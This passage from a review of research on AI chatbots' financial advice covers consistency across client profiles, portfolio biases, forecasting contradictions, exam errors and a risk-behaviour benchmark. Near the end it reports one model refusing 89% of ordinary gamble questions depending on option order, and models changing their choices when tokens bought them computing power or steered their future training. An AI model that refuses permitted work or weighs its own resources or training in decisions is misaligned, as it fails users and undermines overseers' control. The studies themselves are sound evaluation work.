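The figures are averages over the seven models, in percentage points. The warning halved both kinds of movement because the models still had no way to tell the two clients apart. The clarification almost eliminated the unwanted movement and slightly increased the wanted movement. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the information mattered more than the dialogue.

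This is a best case, because the client's replies were clear and the researchers supplied the question. In practice, a client may hesitate, or the chatbot may never ask. The test cost about $64 in fees, compared with about $98 for the rest of the audit.

### Following the advice for a lifetime

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which worked out where people would end up if they followed a chatbot's advice every year of their adult lives. For the study, 1,000 American adults wrote prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and 952 of the responses were kept. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount. Dana's list of seven facts is unusually complete by comparison.

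The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with random pay rises, job losses and market returns. For each year of each life, they picked a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. They sent it to GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which is close to what most ChatGPT users get, and a second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the written advice into dollar amounts. Each year's results became the starting point for the next. In one example, a 26-year-old with a salary of $68,810 and savings of $24,380 asked how to enjoy life more without running down her savings. The advice came to $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving for the year, of which $12,445 went into diversified stock funds.

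Most versions of life-cycle theory imply that people should own diversified stocks, hold a smaller share of them late in life, and keep a reserve for emergencies, though the exact numbers differ. But a third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial assets. In the simulation, almost everyone owned stocks, and the average share was about 65% and declined after age 45. Nearly everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. Investments in single companies, cryptocurrency and gold stayed small. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar patterns.

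So a model can give broadly sensible advice even if no one designed it as a financial adviser. But the comparison makes the advice look better than it would in practice, because the simulated people follow it perfectly for decades. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the average stock share rose by only about 5 percentage points.

The advice also departed from the theory in its details. It implied a *discount factor*, the weight on next year's consumption relative to this year's, of 1.034. Economists expect a figure slightly below 1 because most people prefer to consume sooner. A figure above 1 means the advice had people save more than a standard theory can explain. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below the popular 4% of assets rule of thumb, although the theory called for faster spending. After a job loss, income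 fell by about half and recommended spending fell by almost as much, even though the simulated people had savings to draw on. GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing. If a rise in the market took someone from 60% to 65% in stocks, the advice tended to leave them at 65%.

Choukhmane and colleagues fixed some of these problems with a structured prompt that listed all of the person's finances and told the model to plan over the whole life cycle. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and the discount factor dropped to 0.99, but the model still failed to rebalance.

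Their results qualify two findings from the shorter tests. The advice implied a risk aversion of 5.3, much more cautious than the 0.6 to 2.3 implied by the choices that older and smaller models made between bare pairs of portfolios. A model's risk aversion may therefore depend on whether the prompt describes a client, though the difference between the models could also explain some of the gap. The answers were also less repeatable. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times and converted each written answer into numbers, the stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the answers are normally distributed, two of them differ by about 7 points on average, which is more than Bakshi and colleagues found for any model that replied with a single number. Converting the answers into numbers caused only a small part of this variation.

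This study is compatible with the same-person audit, because averages over 1,000 lives can follow the theory even if one person's portfolio depends heavily on which box she ticked. The box matters less in ordinary chats, since only 40% of the respondents mentioned risk when they asked for investment advice. It matters most where a firm gives the model clients' questionnaire answers.

### What the portfolios contain

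A portfolio can hold the right share of stocks and still hold poorly chosen ones. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes* (2025), asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. They repeated each combination of model, age and risk level ten times and compared the resulting 270 portfolios with a low-cost fund that tracks the world's stock markets.

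They measured five kinds of risk. The models put more than 93% of stock holdings in American companies, against 59% in the fund. They put 5 points more than the fund into technology and 8 points more into consumer businesses such as carmakers and retailers. Up to 28% went into the three stocks with the heaviest recent trading, against 9%. More than half of the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds, and fees were higher. The newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same faults and tilted even more toward a few sectors.

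The comparison is too harsh. The prompt asked for names and ticker symbols, which encourages a list of companies, and an investor who writes in English about dollars may well be American and prefer American stocks. The fund also holds only stocks, so it is an unsuitable benchmark for a cautious client. Even so, no attitude to risk explains paying higher fees or buying whatever was popular last quarter. GPT-5.2 did much better in the lifetime simulations, where only about 1% of the money was outside diversified funds and bonds. The newer model and the different wording could each explain the better result.

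Users can remove some of these faults by asking. Telling ChatGPT "I don't want to pay any management fees" barely lowered the fees and left 48% of the money in single stocks and active funds. A broader request to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked better. It cut the actively managed share by 32 percentage points and brought trend chasing down to the fund's level, though about 80% of the stocks were still American. However, Winder and colleagues knew which mistakes to name, and users with that knowledge have less need of a chatbot.

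### Gender, race and nationality

A client's gender might affect the advice because men and women ask for different things, or because the model treats them differently. Choukhmane and colleagues separated these two effects. When they ran their simulation with only prompts written by women, the average stock share was 2.9 percentage points lower than with prompts written by men, and wealth at age 60 was about 4% lower. Men wrote more about stocks and strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe deposits.

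They then took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman", so any difference between the labels had to come from the model. They did the same for race. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on one year's recommended share of diversified stocks.

| Comparison | Effect of what people wrote | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
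| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black and white | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian and white | −0.65 | −0.16 |

About two-thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the gender label. The effects of the race labels were no larger than chance would produce. For Dana, adding "I am a woman" would move about $270 out of stocks in a year. That is small compared with the $10,000 or more that depends on her risk answer, but it is still a failure of invariance unless there is a reason for a woman with the same finances and wishes to hold fewer stocks. The gap is not unique to GPT-5.2. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Foltyn and Olsson that found an average gender gap of 1.8 points across 33 models.

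This experiment labels gender explicitly. A model may also infer gender from a name, a hobby or an earlier conversation, and the experiment does not measure how it responds to those hints.

In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) varied the names and countries in client profiles. They wrote 1,720 profiles of people in ten countries and asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to score each person's appetite for investment risk. They compared the results with their own points formula, which covers 16 facts, such as income, debts and investment horizon, and gives totals from −14 to 28.

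All eight models overestimated the risk tolerance of the most cautious group, by 7 to almost 13 points on this 42-point scale, while their scores for the most adventurous group were within about a point of the target. This error would put cautious people into risky investments. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the target for each group was a single number near the middle of its range rather than each person's own score.

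The evidence on nationality is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Chawla and colleagues write that GPT-4o gave Nigerian and Indonesian profiles higher risk scores. In their table, Nigerians had the highest average in the middle group, but the lowest in the most adventurous group and an ordinary one in the most cautious. GPT-4o's widest gap between any two countries was 1.6 points, much smaller than its error for cautious clients in every country. They also found that Llama and DeepSeek models showed opposite gender biases, so a test of one model is a poor guide to another.

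### Human advisers

People don't personalize financial advice very well either. Stephen Foerster and co-authors found in 2017 that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, according to Bakshi and colleagues. In 2026, Matthias Rumpf and co-authors compared one language model directly with professional and lay advisers. The model's advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's declared risk tolerance as the human advice.

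Whether the model or the humans respond better depends on how accurate the declaration is. If it is accurate, the model is following the client's wishes and the humans are neglecting them. If only a third of a change in the answer reflects a change in attitude, as the benchmark implies, the humans' weaker response is about the right size. That may be accidental, however, because an adviser who gives everyone much the same portfolio will also respond weakly, and will underreact to a client who has really changed her mind.

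Human advice varies in other ways that the model audits also found. Choukhmane and colleagues point to studies in which professionals gave men and women different advice, again partly because the clients asked for different things. There is no same-person audit of human advisers, in which an adviser sees the same household twice with one answer changed. A researcher can do this with a model without the first reply affecting the second, but a human adviser would probably remember the client.

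## Whether consistent answers are correct answers

The client-profile audits had no answer key, but exam questions do, and forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. Researchers can ask a model such questions in several forms and test whether consistent answers are more accurate.

### Betting against contradictory forecasts

Suppose a chatbot tells Dana that there is a 60% chance that mortgage rates will fall next year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that they won't. These add up to 110%, so a trader who bets against both at those odds is sure to profit, as in the example from Andrews. The trader could sell the chatbot a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if rates fall and a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if they don't, and keep 10 cents either way.

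Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency and applied it to eight models of that time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Their trader deals with a market maker, a program that quotes prices and moves them as people trade. The prices start at the model's own probabilities. If the trader moves a price from p₀ to p, she earns ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. With starting prices of 60% and 50%, her best plan is to move them to about 55% and 45%, which earns her about 1 cent whichever way rates go. If the model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the sure profit is

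−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero only when a and b add up to 1.

This profit is smaller than the 10 cents from the tickets, because the price moves against the trader as she trades. The formula's advantage is that it penalizes contradictions about rare events more heavily. Suppose the chatbot puts the chance that Dana keeps her job at 89% and the chance that she loses it at 1%. The total is also ten points off 100%, but the first answer implies an 11% risk of losing her job and the second gives 1%, which could change how large an emergency fund she needs. The formula gives almost 6 cents for this pair. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 1 cent or more.

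The trader's new prices are also better forecasts than the old ones. Her profit equals the improvement in a standard score for forecasts, so 55% and 45% together score better than 60% and 50% whether or not rates fall. But the guaranteed improvement is tiny. If a well-informed forecaster would have said 10%, 55% is still a terrible forecast, and removing the contradiction corrected almost none of the error.

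### Which contradictions went with bad forecasts

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten consistency checks and ran them on questions from two prediction websites and questions a model generated from news articles. The answers to all the questions were known by late August 2024. The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

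The table shows how strongly the size of a forecaster's contradictions correlated with its Brier score. A value near 1 means forecasters with larger contradictions also made worse forecasts.

| Check | What it requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Longer conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
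| And | Limits on P(A and B), given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | Limits on P(A or B), given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check is the easiest to explain and run, but on the news questions the forecasters that did worse on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The two conditional checks predicted accuracy much better, possibly because they are harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The two best predictors of accuracy are among the three checks it fails.

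The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so all ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam. Choosing the best of ten checks after seeing the results also makes that check look more predictive than it is, although the conditional checks did well on both sets of questions.

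Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer relation between consistency and accuracy in 15 newer models. They applied the betting penalty that Andrews had proposed to forecasts of next-day stock returns for 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025. The models ranked almost the same by consistency as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

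Next-day returns are close to unpredictable, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Some models' training data may also cover the test period, which could distort their accuracy scores. The ranking still helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the most consistent one is good enough.

### Making forecasts agree

Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting contradictions in GPT-4o mini's forecasts would make them more accurate, and it did not reliably do so. They asked the model related questions and replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on the other checks.

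Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, and had another model generate questions related to each test question, such as its opposite or a full set of alternatives. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. The table compares this method with simpler ones. Negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers forecasts that should add up to 100%.

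| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set by formula | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction. One made the forecasts slightly more accurate, and the other made them less accurate. The trained model left some contradictions but was the most accurate of the four. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning behind the forecasts from it, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on weighing the evidence behind conflicting forecasts. The model had also trained on the outcomes of past events, so greater consistency can't explain all of its improvement.

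Training a model for accuracy can make it more consistent as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on forecasting questions. On the Paleka checks, the sure profit fell by 75% for the "and" check and by 33% for paraphrases, but the negation result got worse.

### Giving the same wrong answer every time

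Forecasting studies mostly compare one model with another, but Dana has one answer from one model and wants to know whether to believe it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, who work at the fund company Vanguard, studied individual answers in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (October 2026). They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of 200 questions: two levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts, the CMT exam on reading market charts, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from companies' financial tables.

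They changed each question in up to ten ways and made three versions of each change:

- shuffling the answer options, relabelling them, or rewording the wrong ones;
- paraphrasing the question or translating it into Spanish, French or German;
- adding true background facts or irrelevant text;
- swapping symmetric conditions, or reversing the question so that a different answer is correct;
- repeating the question with different instructions about how to reason.

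Most of these are invariance tests, while reversing the question tests consistency in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues scored the agreement among the original answer and the answers to the three versions as

1 − H/ln n, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Here n is the number of answers and pᵢ is the share for option i. Four identical answers score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.59, a two-two split scores 0.5, and four different answers score 0. Zhang and colleagues called an answer consistent if the score was at least 0.8.

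| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong about six times as often as consistent ones. But 60% of all wrong answers were consistent, because almost 90% of all answers were consistent and even a low error rate among them produced most of the errors. A firm that kept only the consistent answers would cut its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Of the consistent wrong answers, 78% were identical in every version, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have exposed them.

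The share of errors that were consistent was 48% for the first level of the CFA exam, 58% for the harder second level, 60% for the CMT exam and 83% for the FinQA calculations. Repeating a question was therefore least useful for catching errors when the model had to produce its own number, which is what Dana asks it to do.

The result barely changes when Zhang and colleagues raise or lower the threshold, which they present as evidence that it is robust. For multiple-choice questions, this stability mostly follows from how the score is calculated. With four answers, no split gives a score between 0.59 and 1, so every threshold in that range selects the same answers. The same mistake can also appear many times among the 2,014 errors, because each question is counted again for each kind of change and each combination of models used to write and check the versions. The 60% figure is a good reason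 to distrust agreement, but it could be quite different for other questions.

Checking one model's answers against another's is of limited help because the two tend to be wrong on the same questions. On the questions and changes that both models faced, both were consistently wrong in 159 cases, about 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues would have expected if the models erred independently. Some questions are hard for any model, which would produce part of this overlap. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, particularly in FinQA, which is not a professional exam. Where the answer key was right, a client who compared the two chatbots would have found them agreeing on a wrong answer.

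### Detecting an error and certifying an answer

The forecasting and exam results fit together because disagreement and agreement are not equally informative. Let a and b be a model's answers to two versions of one question, and let c be the correct answer. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − c| + |b − c|.

If a model gives two different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is off by half the gap between them or more, because the two errors must add up to at least that gap. A tester can know this without knowing the correct answer. If a chatbot says in one conversation that a loan will cost $840 in interest and in another that the same loan will cost $480, at least one answer is wrong by $180 or more.

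If the two answers are equal, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any c. The answers may both be right or both be wrong by the same $360. Agreement can still make a correct answer more likely, as it did on the finance exams, but by how much depends on how often the model makes stable mistakes on that kind of question. Measuring that requires an answer key. Zhang and colleagues recommend marking a small sample of answers before relying on consistency in a new field, and reporting the error rate among the answers that passed the consistency check.

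If a model gives two different answers about how much of a portfolio to hold in stocks, the disagreement doesn't prove an error if both are defensible. Consistent answers can also follow a bad rule, as with the buyer who passed the GARP consistency test by always choosing the heads asset, whatever its price.

### Saturn's test of British money questions

Exam questions are tidier than the ones people ask chatbots. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports how 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, answered 121 questions on topics such as debt, tax and pensions. Saturn is a British company that sells AI tools to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in general chatbots looking unreliable. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Saturn commissioned the study in July 2026 and had an experienced paraplanner, someone who prepares advisers'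 recommendations, ask each model every question five times.

To pass, an answer had to include everything that a qualified adviser would regard as essential, such as figures, deadlines, rules and warnings. An omission counted as a failure even if every statement in the answer was true. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average. The rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, and 12% on hard ones, which combined several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, passing 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid ones 51%.

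Saturn found that 57% of answers failed, but many of these were incomplete, so the several headlines that said "wrong 57% of the time" overstated the result. Missing figures, limits or deadlines made up 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incompleteness made up 37.1%. If each failed answer belongs to one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they left something out and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers.

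An omission can still be serious. Mint describes a free model that advised someone to repay the debts with the highest interest first, without mentioning that unpaid rent or council tax can have worse consequences in Britain than a credit card balance. Invented claims can do more harm because they give the user a false rule to act on. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* describes a model that said a graduate could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad, when moving could raise the repayments.

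*Can AI answer your money questions?*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes a test with more forgiving marking than Saturn's. Researchers put 15 common questions to five free AI tools and gave each answer up to 20 points for each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Overall scores ranged from 60% to 68%. These scores aren't comparable with Saturn's because the questions and tools differed, but an answer that is right except for one missing deadline could earn most of the points under Which?'s scheme and none under Saturn's.

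Saturn asked each question five times because a model's answers can vary, but neither its public summary nor the press reports give figures for how often the five answers agreed. An average pass rate of 43% could mean that the models pass the same 43% of questions every time, in which case asking again would never reveal a problem. It could also mean that every answer has a 43% chance of passing. About 92% of questions would then get a mixture of passes and failures across the five answers, and a user could often discover a problem by asking again. The reports also give no score for human advisers under the same marking.

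### Why the harder questions fail

Part of the fall from 54% to 12% may come from the marking. If a model gets each required item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every item right on 53% of questions that require six items and 12% of questions that require 20. These item counts are invented, but hard questions with several parts presumably require more items.

The models may also fail because they don't know a rule, calculate badly, or don't combine what they know. Suppose a woman in England earns £110,000 and asks how much income tax she would save by putting £10,000 of it into a pension. She would save £6,000. Of this, £4,000 is the 40% tax she would otherwise pay on the £10,000. The other £2,000 comes from her tax-free allowance, which falls by £1 for every £2 she earns above £100,000. The pension payment lowers her income to £100,000, so she regains £5,000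 of allowance and saves 40% tax on that too. A model that missed the effect on her allowance would answer £4,000.

A model that has never learned the allowance rule will answer £4,000. So will a model that can state the rule but doesn't account for the pension payment's effect on the allowance. A third model might combine the rules correctly but multiply incorrectly. All three fail, and a pass rate can't distinguish these errors, although they need different remedies. Looking up the tax rules would help the first model, and a calculator would help the third. Neither would help the second, which already has the rule and can do the arithmetic, and it might well give the same wrong answer of £4,000 all five times.

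## How far failure on one variable predicts failure on many

The model that can state the allowance rule but doesn't apply it would pass two one-variable tests. It would get the woman's tax right if a tester raised her salary from £80,000 to £110,000 and left out the pension. It would also get the tax saving right if the tester kept her salary at £80,000 and added a £10,000 pension payment. It makes the error only when she has both a salary above £100,000 and a pension payment. Logic can partly settle whether simpler tests that change one fact can predict errors like this, but researchers have only begun to study the rest of the question through experiments.

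### What follows from logic alone

Suppose a chatbot tells Dana to hold 60% in stocks with 25 years to retirement and 80% with 3 years, and the tester has good reason to assume that her pay is safe. Her other six facts also had values when the tester asked, so both answers are outputs of the model's response function for all seven facts. This one pair is enough to show that the full function breaks the rule that the stock share shouldn't rise as retirement nears, whatever the model answers for other clients.

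A pass covers much less, because it applies to only one fact, with the other six held at whatever values the tester happened to use. A *line* is a set of clients who differ in only one fact. With five values per fact, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 lines for each fact, one for every combination of the other six, and 7 × 15,625 = 109,375 lines in total. A test that starts from Dana's profile and varies each fact in turn checks only the seven lines that include her.

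Testing along seven lines, one per variable, would be enough only if the response function were a sum, f = g₁(x₁) + … + g₇(x₇). A longer horizon, for example, would then change the recommendation by the same amount for every client. How well a pass on those lines predicts a pass elsewhere therefore depends on the size of the interactions between variables.

Here is an invented model with just two facts. Its recommended stock share, in percent, is

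share = 20 + 2h − 3hd,

where h is the horizon, from 0 to 10 years, and d is 1 if the client has debt and 0 otherwise.

| | Horizon of 0 years | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No debt | 20% | 40% |
| Debt | 20% | 10% |

A tester who starts from h = 0 and d = 0 and changes one variable at a time finds no fault. The recommended share of stocks rises from 20% to 40% as the horizon grows to ten years, which is the right direction, and adding debt at h = 0 changes nothing. Adding the two effects together predicts 40% for a client with debt and a ten-year horizon, but the model recommends 10%. With debt, the share is 20 − h, so it falls as the horizon grows. Debt can be a good reason to hold fewer stocks, but it's hard to see why a client with debt and a ten-year horizon should hold half as much in stocks as a client with debt and a horizon of zero.

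The fault stays hidden because debt subtracts 3 points per year of horizon, while the slope without debt is 2 points per year. If debt had subtracted only 1 point per year, the slope would have stayed positive and the model would have passed with debt too. Bakshi and colleagues found this milder kind of interaction in their audit, where a higher risk answer still increased the stock allocation for older clients, but by less than for younger ones.

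The argument from failure also requires the one-variable test to use the same kind of prompt as the advice. A choice between two portfolios with no client described isn't a line in Dana's response function. Without evidence linking results on the two kinds of prompt, neither the near-perfect scores that Buchanan and Foster reported on some axioms nor a failure in their tests establishes whether a model's advice obeys the axioms tested.

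### One gamble, asked many ways

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a preprint by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), starts with a single gamble and changes it in stages. At first, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15. The researchers repeated each of these eleven offers 50 times and used how often the model took the sure tokens to estimate its certainty equivalent, which is the sure number of tokens it values as much as the gamble. A model that goes by the average payoff of 10 tokens takes the gamble over 9 sure tokens but accepts 10, so its estimate is about 9.5. Lower estimates indicate more caution.

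They then changed things that should make no difference. They reversed the options, showed the offers together or one at a time, and rewrote the prompt in dozens of ways, including as legal prose and as a detective story. In other versions, they added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday." The table shows how far each kind of change moved the certainty equivalent, in tokens. The first column shows the variation when the prompt stayed the same.

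| Model | Same prompt | Rewritten prompt | Added sentence | Order of options | Offers together or apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 substantially more stable than the other models. But the figures measure variation, and Opus 5 had the highest, so it was the least stable of the four. The mistake probably comes from calling the measure "stability" when higher values mean less stability.

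The zeros slightly overstate reliability. For rewritten prompts and added sentences, the table includes only the 80% of versions whose results varied least, so a few versions may have changed an answer without affecting the score. Some of the added sentences were also relevant, since telling a model that the tokens matter a great deal could reasonably make it more careful.

Among fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the newer and larger ones mostly gave more stable answers, and their answers were closer to the average payoff. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models calculate the average payoff, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If they're right, the perfect scores come from a formula that fits this problem, and a tester can't count on similar scores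 where no formula gives the answer.

### Raising the stakes

The next experiment varied the size of the gamble but not its shape. The gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. A model's risk premium is how far its certainty equivalent falls below the average.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
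| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B | near 0% | near 0% |

Even a test of one variable covers only the range of values tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable on the token gamble, yet at the highest stake it would give up about $800,000 of average payoff for certainty. A smaller range of stakes would not have revealed this. In a separate experiment with a different prompt, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $4 to $200, and the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed.

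Changing the premium with the size of the gamble can be correct. For a client with $50,000 in savings and the risk aversion of 5 used earlier, the standard theory gives a premium of about a tenth of a cent on the $10 gamble and about 41% on the $10 million one. By that standard, the models that changed their answers moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the two that stayed near zero were the furthest off. But the prompt didn't describe a client, and a billionaire should ask for almost no premium on either gamble.

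### Changing two things at once

In another set of tests, each model played for itself, for a human or for another AI system. Five of the nine models played differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI system. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens when it played for itself to 7.76 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the four models that made no distinction.

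The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. Each token was worth $10 for a human, while for an AI system more tokens meant either more computing power or stronger steering of its future answers toward helpful behaviour. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, nearly always by becoming more cautious.

Gemini 3.8 Flash became 0.39 tokens more cautious when the beneficiary changed from itself to a human, and another 0.67 when money was at stake. From the first situation to the last, it became 1.06 tokens more cautious, exactly the sum of the two steps. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the effects of the two changes add in this sequence, and report that they found no evidence of an interaction.

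But the sum could not have come out any other way, apart from rounding. The second step starts where the first one ends, so the two steps must add up to the whole distance. The same is true of the invented model. From no debt and no horizon to ten years is a rise of 20 points, and adding debt then takes away 30, so the total change is −10, even though the two facts interact strongly. To detect an interaction, a tester needs all four corners of the table and has to calculate

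f(10, 1) − f(10, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is 10 − 40 − 20 + 20 = −30 for the invented model and would be zero without an interaction. In the benchmark, the missing corner is a model that plays for itself with money at stake.

The computing-power tests cover all four combinations of two variables: whether the model had the prospect of more computing power, and whether it played for itself or for another AI system. That prospect made Claude Opus 5 more cautious by 0.51 tokens when it played for itself and by 0.89 when it played for another AI system. For Claude Sonnet 5, the changes were 0.00 and 0.22. These differences are signs that the two variables interact, but they're small for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and some could be due to chance.

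### A realistic setting

The last stage replaced tokens with thirteen short scenarios, including choices between crops, medical treatments and ways of building a subway. Most models still followed the average payoff in most of them. One exception was the only scenario about investing, in which the manager of a pension fund for schoolteachers must choose between a fund with a sure annual return over the next decade and one with an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been almost perfectly stable on the token gamble, became strongly risk-averse in this scenario. The researchers define that as giving up more than 20% of the average, so both models would accept a sure return below 5.6% in place of an average of 7%.

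Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, and two of its published answers show how much its reasoning can vary. In one, it chose a sure return of 5% over the gamble because, it said, the teachers could not absorb a bad decade. In the other, it chose the gamble over the same sure return and claimed that even an investor with a risk aversion of 10 would value the gamble as much as a sure return of about 5.9%.

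That figure is wrong. A single draw decides all ten years, so $1 becomes either $3.11 or $1.22, as the answer had calculated. For an investor with a risk aversion of 10, this gamble is worth a sure return of only about 2.8% a year. The 5.9% is what the formula gives for a one-year gamble. Opus 5 had the right formula and horizon but failed to combine them, much like the model in the tax example. Under the same theory, anyone with a risk aversion above about 2.8 should take the sure 5%, so the cautious answer was easy to defend.

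Stability also depended on the scenario. When a bad result had a stated mechanical consequence, such as the closing of a bridge, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range between the two payoffs. When the bad result was just a smaller quantity, such as lower revenue, the certainty equivalent moved by 15% to 24%. Each pair of percentages comes from three specially written cases, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, answers to Dana's question are likely to be less stable, because her question doesn't state a fixed consequence of savings falling below a certain level.

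Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused too many questions. In one scenario, it refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A test that scores only the numbers a model gives would miss this failure.

### Why a model should sometimes change its answer

Mikaelson and colleagues think a model's risk attitude should nearly always be stable, meaning that it stays the same when only the wording changes. They are less sure that it should be consistent across situations, because people have good reasons to take fewer risks with someone else's money, with larger sums, or where the law imposes a duty of care. For example, a doctor and a gambler facing the same numbers shouldn't necessarily make the same choice.

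A model is harder to predict if its caution changes with the amount at stake. In the paper's example, a hedge fund manager who is indifferent to risk tests a model on a small sum, likes the result, and hands over the whole portfolio. The model becomes more cautious with the larger sum, and the manager misses millions in gains. The model may have behaved sensibly throughout, but the small test was a poor guide to how it would manage the portfolio.

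A model can also be consistent because it ignores the scenario. Among answers that chose the higher average payoff, the share that didn't engage with the scenario at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Ignoring the scenario makes the newer model easier to predict, and it may do no harm in a choice between two subway plans. In financial advice, the equivalent would be a recommendation that depends on the returns and ignores Dana's children.

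### Reasons to expect a link

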